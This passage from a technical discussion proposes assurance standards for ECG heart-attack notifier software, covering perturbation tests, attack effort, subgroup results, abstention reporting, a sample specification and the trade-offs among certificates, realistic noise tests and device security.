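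The standard also has to specify where software measures the ST level. The device in *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Wearable 12-Lead Electrocardiographic Platform* measures it 80 ms after the J point, while the international criteria measure it at the J point. If the segment slopes upward at 1 mV per second, the two measurements differ by 0.08 mV.

An assurance standard would need to specify **the perturbation sets and their causes**. Suppose the network in the stop-sign example works up to a fog level of 0.5. That is good enough only if the car never drives in thicker fog, and engineers can check this because they know the perturbation represents fog. A hospital can measure how much muscle noise its ECGs contain and compare the result with the tested range. It can't do this if the range is given only as "perturbations up to ε", with no stated cause.

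For each perturbation set, the standard must specify whether the classifier should keep its original output, change to a new one, or ask for another recording, and what evidence supports that rule. The evidence will often come from ECG readers. *Diagnostic Quality Assessment for Low-Dimensional ECG Representations* (2022) offers a usable design, with 32 original and 32 reconstructed recordings shown on a standard ECG grid. Twelve recordings appeared twice, which lets a tester measure how often readers contradict themselves. The standard must also define how much agreement among readers is enough. Tramèr and colleagues, for instance, counted a digit as changed only if more than 70% of people gave it the same new label.

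Measuring the ST level is a more reliable check on ST elevation than cardiologists' readings. In *AI-enhanced reconstruction of the 12-lead electrocardiogram via 3-leads with accurate clinical assessment*, cardiologists recognized only 68.7% of the original ECGs that showed signs of an ST-elevation heart attack, although they raised no false alarms.

The report should state the type of result, the confidence level and whether the result applies to each patient or only on average. "99.9% robust" could mean that 99.9% of recordings have a certificate, that the classifier gets a noisy recording wrong one time in a thousand, or that an attack failed on 999 recordings out of 1,000.

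The standard would need to specify a minimum attack effort because, where no certificate exists, a high score may only mean that the attack was weak. The tester should attack the whole program, including its filters, with several methods, and keep doubling the number of steps until doubling them raises the success rate by less than one percentage point. It also helps to check, as a control, that the same attack defeats a similar network with no defence.

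A standard would need to require separate results for each patient subgroup and recording device. If 5% of patients have a pacemaker and the classifier fails on 20% of them, its overall failure rate can still be 1%. The NHS guidance warns that a high average is little evidence of how well a classifier handles rare conditions with few examples in the data. For devices, Han and colleagues call for new data from each version of the recording device.

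**Abstention and poor signals.** A classifier could misleadingly report no errors by rejecting every difficult recording. In a pilot by Wu and colleagues, for example, they deliberately reversed the sign of blood pressure in the data, and their plausibility check then excluded all 61 patients. They reported the violation rate in a table as 0%, with a footnote explaining that no case was testable. A standard should require the number of rejected recordings beside every error rate. It also needs a test with unreadable traces, where rejection is the right output.

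**Retesting after changes.** In the AMLAS example, engineers move the network to a smaller computer that stores its weights less precisely, then repeat the verification there. Verification should also be repeated after a filter change, even if the network stays identical. Raising a filter's cutoff from 0.05 to 0.5 Hz can distort the ST segment, so the earlier results may no longer apply. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, it remains unclear under EU law when a modified learning system needs a new assessment. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends records that trace evidence to a particular software version, which would at least show when a test result is out of date.

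### A sample specification for a heart-attack notifier

The notifier in this example reads 12-lead ECGs from adults with chest pain and alerts emergency staff when a trace meets the ST-elevation criteria. All numbers except the diagnostic limits are illustrative.

An ECG is "clearly positive" if two neighbouring leads are each at least 0.05 mV above their limits. It is "clearly negative" if every pair of neighbouring leads includes at least one that is more than 0.05 mV below its limit. The tests leave out the ECGs in between, where a small measurement error could change the answer.

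| Clause | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Prompts an urgent reading by a physician; never rules out a heart attack |
| Harms | Missed alert: delayed treatment. False alert: unnecessary call-out and possibly an invasive procedure |
| Signal and units | Stored file in millivolts at 500 Hz, before the notifier's own filter; ST level measured at the J point |
| Perturbation sets | Electrode and muscle noise; slow electrode drift; file edits of up to 10 µV per sample; added ST elevation |
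| Right output | Unchanged under noise, drift and small edits; alert once added elevation makes the ECG clearly positive |
| Confidence | 95% for failure rates; 99.9% for each certificate |
| Attack effort | Full access to the program; 100 gradient steps from each of 10 random starts, then doubled as above; one attack that sees only the output |
| Subgroups | Sex, age under 40 or over, hospital, model of ECG machine |
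| Abstention | "Repeat the ECG" for at most 2% of original and 10% of noisy recordings |
| Retesting | All tests after any change to the network, alert threshold or filters |

In the noise test, the tester collects 100 clearly positive and 100 clearly negative ECGs from each of 15 hospitals, for a total of 3,000 patients. Each ECG receives a different ten-second noise excerpt with a root-mean-square voltage of 0.03 mV in every lead. Five minutes of noise from each of 100 people would supply enough non-overlapping excerpts. If the noise differs from beat to beat, averaging ten beats reduces its effect on a simple ST measurement to about 0.013 mV, so good software should still classify the ECGs correctly.

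The noise may change at most eight outputs from right to wrong among the 1,500 positive ECGs, and at most eight among the 1,500 negative ones. Eight failures in 1,500 give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.96% for this mix of hospitals and this noise. A notifier with a true failure rate of 0.5% in one group would exceed the limit for that group about a third of the time.

**Worst-case test.** The first part requires a certificate for slow drift. Each of the nine measuring electrodes may carry a 0.3 Hz wave of up to 0.05 mV, with any timing. Two numbers, its sine and cosine amplitudes, describe each wave, so the set has 18 dimensions instead of 60,000, and the largest perturbation in it has an L2 norm of 0.05 × √9 = 0.15 mV. Two such waves add up to another wave of the same frequency, so the tester can apply randomized smoothing to the 18 numbers. With a standard deviation of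 0.1 mV for each number, a recording is certified if the lower confidence bound on the winning vote share is at least 93.3%.

The drift can shift the measured ST level by at most 0.019 mV, so the correct answer doesn't change for ECGs that are clearly positive or clearly negative. To pass, the notifier must be both correct and certified on at least 95% of the 3,000 ECGs. The certificate applies only to drift at 0.3 Hz and only to the smoothed notifier, so the maker would have to sell the smoothed version.

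The second part is an attack that may change every sample in the file by up to 10 µV. After the required attack effort, the notifier must still be right on 95% of the ECGs. Many existing networks would probably fail, judging by how Han and colleagues' rhythm classifier performed under the smooth attack. A certificate isn't realistic for this part because smoothing at the usual 99% vote share would need noise of about 1 mV, which is as tall as a typical QRS complex.

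The margin must be at least 2ε, because such edits can move the measured ST level by that much. A margin of 0.05 mV therefore protects the label only up to ε = 0.025 mV. With a larger ε, the specification would sometimes require the classifier not to raise an alarm on a trace that meets the criteria for a heart attack.

The population test must use 15 hospitals that supplied no development data and that together use at least five models of ECG machine. On the unaltered ECGs from each hospital, the notifier must detect at least 90 of the 100 positive cases and raise no alert for at least 95 of the 100 negative cases. If the hospitals are a random sample and all 15 pass, there is 95% confidence that at most 18% of similar hospitals would fail the same test.

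If a notifier must pass at every hospital, a good one can easily fail by chance when samples are small. A notifier with a true sensitivity of 93% everywhere would detect at least 90 of 100 positive ECGs at all 15 hospitals only about a quarter of the time. Larger samples would be fairer but slow to collect. The hospital with 304 usable call-outs took two years to collect them, and not all of those ECGs would be clearly positive.

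In the ST-elevation test, the tester takes 300 clearly negative ECGs from different patients and raises the ST segment of every beat, first to 0.05 mV below the limit and then to 0.05 mV above it. In V2 and V3, these levels are 0.10 and 0.20 mV for a 50-year-old woman and 0.15 and 0.25 mV for a man of the same age. The notifier may alert on at most eight ECGs at the lower level and miss at most eight at the upper level, which limits each error rate to 4.8% at 95% confidence.

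Edits to the limb leads must satisfy the equations that link them. Raising II and III by 0.15 mV leaves lead I unchanged, raises aVF by 0.15 mV, and lowers aVR and aVL by 0.075 mV. Real heart attacks in the heart's lower wall often produce a similar dip in aVL.

*ECG-RSI* provides a procedure for such edits, although its purpose is to create training data. Its software changes one feature, measures the whole waveform again and accepts the result only if two errors are small:

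target error = |(new value − old value) − intended change|

drift = |new value − old value|, for each feature that should stay the same.

The notifier test could allow a target error of 0.01 mV and a 4 ms drift in QRS duration. Physicians should still inspect the accepted traces, because physicians who reviewed *ECG-RSI*'s edits sometimes found unintended changes to other features.

Editing real recordings seems safer than simulating whole ECGs. In *MedalCare-XL* (2022), two clinicians could tell simulated ECGs with heart disease from real ones 83% of the time. *Improving Myocardial Infarction Detection via Synthetic ECG Pretraining* (2025) found only moderate agreement between its synthetic ECGs and real data. A notifier that fails to flag a synthetic heart attack may be reacting to artificial features of the ECG. ECGs taken before and during a brief balloon blockage of a coronary artery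 would avoid this problem, but they are scarce.

Passing all four tests would show that the notifier applies the ST-elevation criteria reliably, but those criteria miss many blocked arteries. Software that aims to detect the blockage directly should sometimes alert below the limit. For that software, the last test would require an alert at the upper level and a risk score that never falls as the ST segment rises.

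### Certificates, realistic noise or device security

Han and colleagues recommend mathematical proofs. The best argument for them is that a valid certificate doesn't depend on the tester's skill and stays valid when someone publishes a stronger attack. But a standard built only on certificates would reward manufacturers for choosing perturbation sets that are easy to certify. It would also miss noise outside those sets, poor performance at a new hospital, and a notifier that fails to respond to real ST elevation. Paterson and colleagues accept formal proofs as one kind of evidence, but warn that the methods don't scale to many industrial networks and that robustness to small changes "can lose semantic meaning".

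The case for realistic noise tests is that noise affects patients every day, while attacks on clinical ECGs remain hypothetical. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* (2026) reports that movement causes false arrhythmia alarms in wearable monitors and limits their use. Noise tests work on any classifier, and a hospital can use the results to estimate how many errors to expect. If a hospital records 20,000 ECGs a year, 10% are as noisy as the test recordings, and the classifier gets 1% of those wrong, the hospital should expect about 20 errors a year. The estimate is unreliable if the hospital's noise differs from the test noise. Noise tests also don't protect against someone who edits files, since a harmful edit can be far smaller than the noise.

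*Beyond Input Stability*, a 2026 preprint on cardiac wearables, argues that stability under small input changes is the wrong definition of robustness for these devices and that the security of the whole device should come first. Its reason is that attackers can also inject signals at the sensor, tamper with the supply chain or replace the device's built-in software. Software replacement is the strongest example, because someone who controls the software can display any diagnosis, however robust the classifier is.

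The preprint's experiment used 87,906 heartbeats from the MIT-BIH database and a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The random forest detected 96.2% of abnormal beats without an attack, 50.9% under FGSM and 45.3% under an attack built on a substitute model. The result for the substitute-model attack shows that keeping a model secret is a poor defence. The FGSM result is harder to interpret because decision trees have no useful gradient, so FGSM must have used a gradient from another source. Both attacks change the classifier's input, so the experiment is better evidence of a fragile classifier than of weak device security.

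*Beyond Input Stability* also tested whether simple checks on the ECG signal could detect attacks that smooth its amplitude. The checks had AUCs from 0.274 to 0.553, where 0.5 is guessing. The preprint calls this near chance, but 0.274 is well below it. The check with that AUC scored the attacked signal as more natural than the genuine one in about 73% of comparisons, so reversing its scores would have given an AUC of 0.726. An attacker who knew about the reversal could presumably adapt. The preprint proposes comparing the ECG with other sensors instead, and describes this as an open research problem.

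Device security can stop some attacks that no robustness test covers. In a replay attack, for example, someone sends a genuine old ECG in place of the new one. The classifier may read it correctly, so the system has to verify the patient and the recording time as well as the waveform. But even a perfectly secure device can misread a noisy ECG or perform badly at a new hospital, and perfect security is unlikely in wearables. The *2025 Japanese Heart Rhythm Society / Japanese Circulation Society Consensus Statement* (2025) lists modification, replay and malicious code among the known attacks on portable ECG devices, and notes that cost, memory, computing power and battery life limit the defences. It recommends several layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't expose the whole system. A classifier that withstands small edits could be one of those layers.
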